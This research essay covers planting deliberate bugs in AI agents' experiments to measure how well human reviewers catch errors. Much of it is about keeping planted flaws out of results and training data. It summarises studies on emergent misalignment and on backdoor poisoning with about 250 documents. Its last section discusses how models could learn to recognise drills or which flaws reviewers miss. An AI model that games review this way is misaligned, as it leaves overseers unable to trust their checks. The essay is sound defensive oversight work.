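Planting bugs mainly provides an estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch, which a count of caught errors leaves out. At 4.5 hours per bug, a rough estimate takes 20 bugs and 90 hours, and a more precise one takes 100 bugs and 450 hours. In 90 hours, second reviewers could instead check 60 experiments that had passed review, but those would contain only about two missed errors. Spending 90 hours seems reasonable for a team that doesn't know whether it catches 30% or 80% of serious errors. Once it knows, it has less reason to keep spending 27 hours a month on planting unless planting also makes reviewers better.

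### Cheaper drills

A reusable library of bugs would shorten the slowest step, which is preparing each bug. For a data leak, an entry might contain the altered line, a script that inserts it and reruns the experiment, and a list of the numbers that should change. If this cut preparation from three hours per bug to one, the monthly total for six bugs would fall from 27 hours to 15. Several teams could share a library, and reviewers would then take longer to learn to recognise its bugs. Someone would still have to check that each bug changed the conclusion of the new experiment.

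The repeat reviews would then take the most time, at nine hours. The organiser could avoid them by slipping an altered copy of an old, already reviewed experiment into the queue, much as airport software shows screeners a bag that doesn't exist. This doesn't save any time, because the copy is an extra experiment that takes 90 minutes to review, but it doesn't delay a current experiment as long as nobody recognises the old one.

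Another way to save time is to plant bugs only where a mistake would matter most. Agarwal and colleagues found practitioners recommending something similar for review itself, with people approving only the important changes and automated checks handling routine ones. If 40 of the invented team's 200 experiments feed into a paper or a decision to release a model, planting bugs in 3% of those means about 1.2 bugs a month and takes five to six hours. However, the team would need almost 17 months to collect 20 scores, and the planted bugs would produce false results in the experiments where those could do the most damage. This approach would be a poor way to measure review, but would better suit a team that mainly wants its reviewers to stay careful with important work.

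Short practice sessions take the least time per verdict. If all ten reviewers do the 20-extract session described earlier, reviewing takes 33 hours and making the bugs takes perhaps 30, for 100 verdicts on planted bugs. Live planting would take 450 hours to produce as many. However, the 100 verdicts cover only ten different bugs, and they don't measure how attentive reviewers are in their ordinary work. A one-hour version with six extracts, three of them with bugs, would take the team ten hours, about 3% of its monthly reviewing time.

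A team could also free up time for a drill by choosing an agent whose work needs less review. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Across 200 experiments, that gap would be 19 reviews, or about 29 hours, slightly more than the basic time the drill needs. A research team would want far better than 76% reliability, and the saving might be different at that level.

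### Delays, interruptions and tired reviewers

A drill can also delay the experiment, which a count of reviewer hours doesn't show. If experiments normally wait three days for a reviewer, one with a planted bug waits three days, goes back to the organiser, and may then wait three more. He et al. found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to acceptance, although they didn't go through more rounds of revision, and a drill adds a round. A delay of a few days may not matter for an exploratory experiment, but it could hold up a model's release or make a team miss a conference deadline.

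Drills also interrupt people. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 28% of developers said reviewing affected their other duties at least half the time, and one interviewee kept hearing colleagues ask, "When do I do my own work?" Some said they now switched between tasks more often, though others saw this as part of the job. The six repeat reviews may take only nine hours, but each one requires somebody to stop other work and learn how an unfamiliar experiment works.

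In the same survey, 56% of respondents agreed that code review drained them more than it used to, and 24% disagreed. Someone who has just spent 90 minutes writing careful objections may be annoyed to learn that the flaw was planted as a test. In their study of phishing campaigns, Brunken and her co-authors note that other researchers had already identified lost productivity and damaged trust as hidden harms of those tests.

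The organiser could stop planting bugs in the weeks before a deadline. That would save reviewers time when they are busiest, but the scores would leave out the weeks when reviewers are probably most likely to miss a bug.

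## Keeping planted flaws out of published results and training data

Even after a reviewer catches a planted bug, the team's files contain a false result that somebody may believe until the organiser restores the original experiment and deals with everything that came from the altered one. Ordinary review also won't reliably stop such results. At a planting rate of 3% and a catch rate of 60%, reviewers on the invented team would approve about 29 altered experiments a year.

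### How a planted result escapes

A planted flaw could spread to other experiments through shared code. In the medical experiment, the leak adds 132 reworded test answers to the training data, which raises the new method's score from 81% to 83.5%. Programmers usually change code on a branch, a separate version that they later merge into the one everybody uses. If a reviewer approves the altered script and somebody merges it, every later experiment that uses the script will have the same leak.

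The result can also spread without the code. A colleague might put it on a slide, or another agent might read the results table and test even more reworded answers for a week. Many agents keep notes from one task to the next, so the agent that ran the altered experiment might note that rewording adds 2.5 points and keep planning experiments around that after the organiser has repaired the script.

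Stored files are easy to overlook. To save time, the script may keep its 1,320 reworded answers in a cache, a folder of intermediate results that later runs reuse. If the organiser restores the original line but doesn't clear the cache, the script may load the old list, and the supposedly clean experiment will score 83.5% again. A checkpoint, a saved copy of a model, can also pass on the leak if someone starts another experiment from it.

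Planted bugs could also get into a future model's training data. A laboratory may train models on its agents' logs and its reviewers' verdicts, and an altered experiment that a reviewer approved would look like an example of good work. If reviewers catch 60% of both real and planted flaws, they approve about 48 experiments with real errors a year, as well as the 29 with planted bugs. Leaving those 29 in the data would increase the number of wrongly approved examples by about 60%.

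Sometimes a planted hazard escapes because the person who should remove it is busy. In January 2010, Slovak border police tested sniffer dogs at Poprad airport by hiding explosives in passengers' luggage without their knowledge. According to the interior ministry's account in The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors*, a dog found the explosives and its handler removed one batch, but another job called him away before he removed a second, and he forgot to go back. The passenger flew to Dublin with 90 grams of explosives in his baggage, and the head of the border police stepped down, according to DW's *Security botch-up*. HeraldNet's *Slovak security test ends with explosives on plane* describes a French exercise six years earlier in which police lost a bag of plastic explosives after hiding it in a passenger's luggage.

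According to the ministry, the dog passed its test, so a drill that records only whether the reviewer caught the bug would count the incident as a success.

### How hospital pharmacies remove planted errors

Hospital pharmacies also plant errors in real work, and a forgotten one could harm a patient. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Technician Checking Validation Program (TCVP)* covers technicians who check medicines that other technicians have prepared. To qualify to check "unit-of-use carts", a trainee must check 1,500 doses over five sessions. In each session, a pharmacist plants at least three errors, records them, and rechecks every dose after the trainee finishes. The pharmacist must make sure all the planted errors are gone before anyone distributes the medicines. Qualified technicians face similar unannounced tests, monthly at first and less often if they keep passing.

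A trainee may make three errors in the 1,500 doses and still pass. With the minimum of 15 planted errors, a trainee could miss a fifth of them and qualify, so the pharmacist has to expect some to be missed. The full recheck can find those, along with real errors. It is a better safeguard than working through a list because it can also find planted errors that the pharmacist forgot to write down. A research team gets some of the same protection by reviewing the clean version of an altered experiment.

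The Oregon rule has one weakness, which is that the pharmacist who plants the errors can also be the one who confirms their removal.

Other hospitals' safeguards are harder to judge. In *Pharmacy Technician Unit Dose Certification Program*, Paluck, Thompson and Dumontet (1995) describe a Canadian hospital that certified technicians by having them check medicines for six wards, with three or four errors planted in each ward's medicines. They don't explain how staff removed the errors or whether any reached a ward. Over seven months in 1992, wards reported 33 errors among 208,592 strips of medicine that pharmacists or technicians had already checked. The count relied on nurses to notice and report problems, and Paluck and colleagues don't say whether any of the 33 were planted.

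*Detection and correct handling of prescribing errors in Dutch hospital pharmacies* tested 57 pharmacies by planting 40 errors in the medication records of three invented patients, so a missed error couldn't harm a real patient. A panel of hospital pharmacists devised the errors.

The rules published by the Wisconsin Legislature require planted errors in a technician's practical training, with at least two simulated examples each of the wrong drug, the wrong strength and the wrong formulation, and of omitted medicines where the packaging makes that possible. In the validation stage that follows, the technician has to check at least 500 items over at least five days and a pharmacist has to audit every check, but the rules don't require planted errors.

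A planted pill is easier to deal with than a planted result because it stays in one place until somebody moves it. Several people can copy a result within an hour, and the original file won't show that they did.

### Six safeguards and one leak

An organiser could adapt the pharmacy procedure to experiments in six steps. Each mainly protects against different escape routes:

| Safeguard | Main routes it closes |
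|---|---|
| Plant the bug in an isolated copy | Merged branches, shared caches and checkpoints, agents' notes |
| List every affected file and output before the review | Files that nobody remembers to remove |
| Set an expiry date | People and agents building on the result during a long delay |
| Block the release of listed items and anything made from them | Merging, publication and export to training data |
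| Remove the bug, rerun the experiment and review the clean version | Leftover caches, altered tables and write-ups |
| Have a second person check the removals against the register | The organiser's own mistakes |

For the medical experiment, the organiser copies the code, data and cached files into a folder where programs run without write access to the team's shared storage. The agent works from a copy of its notes, and the organiser deletes that copy later. The reviewer opens the altered experiment from the ordinary queue, so it looks like any other.

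Slovakia made a similar change after the Dublin incident. The Slovak Spectator (2010) reported that police would continue to train sniffer dogs but could no longer put real explosives into travellers' luggage.

Isolation doesn't stop people from reading the false result, so the organiser also needs a complete register entry. For this leak, the entry should cover the altered script, the cached list of reworded answers, the new method's trained model and its predictions, the log, the results table, the write-up, and the agent's notes and messages. The organiser adds the reviewer's verdict once there is one. The entry can omit the old method's model because that model never uses the reworded answers.

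The entry should also include a hash of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents. Searching for the hash will find exact copies, even renamed ones. It won't find the number 83.5 in a slide, so the organiser also needs a record of who has opened or downloaded the results.

The expiry date is for drills that nobody finishes. If experiments normally wait three days for a reviewer, the organiser might allow five working days. After that, the original replaces the altered version, reviewed or not. The reminder should also go to someone else, because an organiser who has forgotten the drill may overlook the reminder too.

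A release block is more reliable than a warning. The explosives reached Dublin even though Slovakia sent a message about them to Servisair, a baggage company at Dublin airport, and the pilot knew about them before take-off, according to Servisair's spokesman. The Irish Times' *Slovak telex said no threat from explosive* reports that the message described the sample as "not dangerous". The spokesman said that Servisair received hundreds of such messages every day.

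A release block doesn't depend on anyone reading a message. The software blocks attempts to merge, publish or export anything in the register or anything it can trace back to a listed item. If another agent trains a model on the cached answers, the block should cover that model too. Tracing requires the laboratory to record which files each run used, and the block still won't stop someone from typing a number into a slide.

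The block could also reveal the drill. If approved experiments normally merge within a minute, a reviewer may notice one that doesn't. The team could make every approved experiment wait a day before release, which would hide the altered ones but slow everyone's work. The team also needs a plan for experiments that the reviewer rejects. If the queue automatically returns them to the agent, the agent might start a week of work to fix a problem that the organiser is about to remove.

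After the verdict and the reveal, the organiser restores the original line and reruns the script with an empty cache. Training involves some randomness, so the organiser should reuse the original random settings to make the scores comparable. The new method should score 81%, as it did before the planting. If it scores 83.5%, some altered material is still there. A reviewer then checks the clean version.

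Suppose the access record shows that two colleagues opened the results table during the drill. The organiser writes to both, and one replies that the flawed figure is in her slides for the next day's meeting. She can correct it before anyone else sees it.

Finally, a second person checks that each item listed in the register is gone. If a bug affects ten items and the organiser has a 1% chance of overlooking each, about 10% of drills will leave something behind, or about seven of the invented team's 72 drills a year. A second person who finds nine out of ten of these leftovers would reduce that to less than one a year. The 1% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the second person doesn't simply repeat the organiser's mistakes.

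### When the register is wrong

In May 2016, a security firm ran an exercise for dog handlers at Old Trafford, Manchester United's stadium. Four days later, minutes before a match, a staff member found a realistic fake pipe bomb left behind from the exercise in a toilet. The stadium was evacuated, army bomb disposal experts came, and the league postponed the match.

The register showed nothing wrong. Police Professional's *Inquiry call after ex-officer admits 'I'm to blame' for fake bomb fiasco* reports that the firm's managing director, Chris Reid, had signed a document confirming that he had collected 14 items, including the fake bomb. According to IFSEC Global, Reid said he had confused the fake bomb with a similar item not used in the exercise.

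BBC's *Old Trafford evacuation* cites the club's statement that sniffer dogs could not have found the device on match day because it contained no explosives. Research teams' automatic checks may likewise miss a leftover bug. A check for exact duplicates, for example, won't find reworded test answers.

A second person with the list of hiding places could have checked the toilet. In a planted-bug drill, a second person should open the files and compare their hashes with those of the originals, because the organiser's ticks only record what the organiser believes. Each planted item also needs its own number so that nobody mistakes one altered script for another.

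This doesn't help if an item was never in the register. Suppose the copy isn't fully isolated because its script saves reworded answers to a cache the whole team shares, and the organiser doesn't know this. The second person confirms that every listed item is gone, and the clean rerun uses an empty cache and scores 81%. Three weeks later, another agent loads the old list from the shared cache for a new experiment, and 132 test answers leak into its training data.

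The leak isn't in the register, so it counts as a real error under the team's rule. The owner of the new experiment gets the blame for something the organiser did.

To prevent this, the laboratory can automatically record the contents of shared storage before and after each drill. The second person should review the changes before reading the register, then compare the two. The new cache file would appear among the changes but not in the register, and somebody would have to explain it. On a busy system, many changes will come from other people's work, so the comparison will be quicker if the software also records which run created each file.

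If someone finds a flaw that resembles a recently planted bug, the organiser should also check whether the two are connected, even if the register seems to rule that out. A good register still makes this search much smaller, because the team can start with the listed files and everything made from them.

### Labels that don't warn the reviewer

The organiser has to warn everybody about an altered results table except the reviewer, who is most likely to read it. Labelling the table "planted bug" would stop others from copying it into a slide by mistake, but the reviewer would see the label too.

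One solution is to keep the labels outside the files, in a database that the merging, publishing and export software can read but reviewers can't. The software looks up each file by its hash or experiment number. But this protection doesn't work once a file leaves the laboratory's systems, and even a small edit changes the hash, so a lookup by hash fails. Colleagues also can't see the label, so they depend on the software to stop them from using a flawed file.

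A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that people put in a document so that a data filter can find it later. Because the string is part of the text, it stays with the text when someone copies it. Benchmark makers use canaries to ask developers to leave test questions out of training data. But if only altered experiments contained a canary, a reviewer or an AI assistant could find every experiment with a planted bug by searching for the string.

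The organiser could avoid this by giving every experiment its own random string, whether or not it contains a planted bug. Only the register would list which strings belong to altered experiments. The reviewer couldn't use the strings to identify altered experiments, but the export software could look them up in the register and leave those experiments out. After the reveal, the organiser can add a plain warning and a standard canary to any altered files that the team keeps.

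A canary only works if the people who assemble the training data search for it, and there are signs that this filtering can fail. Users have found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B could reproduce the canary string from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The models' developers clearly hadn't removed every document containing the string, though this doesn't prove that the models trained on the test questions, since the string also appears on web pages that discuss it. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally ended up in the training data.

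A model that can't reproduce a canary may still have trained on the document that contained it. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) used canaries to measure how much of its training data a language model memorises. Two models with different training settings reached almost the same accuracy but differed significantly in how well they memorised the same canary.

The same paper gives a reason to keep planted bugs out of training data rather than rely on training methods to stop a model memorising them. Memorisation began early in training and affected even very rare text. Early stopping and dropout, two common ways to prevent overtraining, weren't enough to stop the memorisation. Only differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example, eliminated it, but made the model somewhat less useful.

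A laboratory has more control over its own data than over other people's. It can put a harmless document containing a canary into its export system and check that the filter removes the document. When the filter finds a canary, it should remove the whole experiment. Otherwise, a system that splits documents into pieces might discard the page with the canary and keep the page with the false result.

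### What flawed training data can do to a model

There is evidence that training on flawed material can affect a model in unexpected ways, though it comes from more extreme cases than a few leftover bugs. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues took finished language models and fine-tuned them (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) using answers that contained insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

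Betley and colleagues used 6,000 examples, all containing insecure code. The effect was weaker with only 500 different examples. A laboratory's training data, by contrast, would contain a few dozen planted bugs a year mixed with a much larger amount of sound work.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later produced a similar effect by training models on bad medical advice, including a model with only half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers reported the same year that further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

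The models did not become broadly misaligned when the training data presented the insecure code as educational, so the explanation around the code seems to matter as well as the code itself. If the same is true of experiments, a drill record that includes the organiser's explanation of the planted flaw should do less harm than one in which an agent presents a leaked result as genuine. An export program that kept the script and write-up but dropped the explanation would remove the part that makes the record safer.

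Deliberate attacks show that a small amount of data can corrupt a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models on malicious documents to give them a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. About 250 documents were enough, and the number needed stayed almost the same as models grew from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and datasets grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

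The invented team could produce that many documents in a year. Its 72 planted bugs would leave 288 if each produced an altered script, log, results table and write-up. But the attackers' documents were all designed to teach the model the same response to the same phrase, while planted bugs differ from one another and have no phrase in common.

Organisers could accidentally make planted bugs more alike. A reusable library would put the same altered line into many experiments. A standard canary would put the same string next to every planted bug, and if the training-data filter failed, a model might learn to associate the two. That association probably wouldn't matter in ordinary work, where the string never appears, but giving each experiment its own string would prevent it.

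Neither line of research tested whether a few ordinary bugs noticeably change a model, and large training sets already contain plenty of faulty code. Reviewers' verdicts are a more immediate concern, because a laboratory may use them to reward its agents directly. Suppose the organiser introduces a leak by changing a line partway through an agent's run, and the agent doesn't notice. Training on the reviewer's verdict would reward the agent for missing the leak if the reviewer approves the experiment, and penalise it for the organiser's change if the reviewer objects. The simplest rule is to exclude the altered run and its verdict from training, and to keep the clean run with its own verdict.

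### Models that learn to recognise drills

Excluding drill records also stops models from learning what a drill looks like. An AI assistant trained on two years of drill records might learn that planted leaks tend to be in lines whose style differs slightly from the rest of the script. It would then flag the organiser's leaks more often than the agents' own, and the team's catch rate would rise even if reviewers caught no more real errors. An agent might also recognise an altered line during its run and mention the drill in its log, where the reviewer could read it.

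A worse risk is that the records could teach an agent which serious flaws reviewers tend to approve. Bowkis and colleagues already expect training on human approval to concentrate errors among those that people miss. Drill records would provide a list of examples, including the reviewers' mistakes. The organiser should therefore keep the register and the training data made from it where agents can't read them.

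Publishing the bugs creates the same problem outside the laboratory. Other teams would benefit from a shared library, but anyone collecting text from the web could add it to a training set. A canary would help only if the people collecting the text looked for it. Teams could instead share the library privately and publish only a few examples they no longer plan to use.

A laboratory may still want to train an AI reviewer on its drills, since they are a rare source of serious flaws with known answers. It could keep the disclosure of the planted bug attached to each record and use the trained model only for reviewing. The team should then stop using those bugs to score reviewers who have the model's help.

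The team can also test whether the model has learned to find flaws or only to recognise the organiser's habits. Someone who has never made bugs for the team could write a new set of about the same difficulty, with sound experiments mixed in. If the model catches 85% of the organiser's latest bugs but only 50% of the new person's, with a similar rate of false alarms, it has probably learned the organiser's style.
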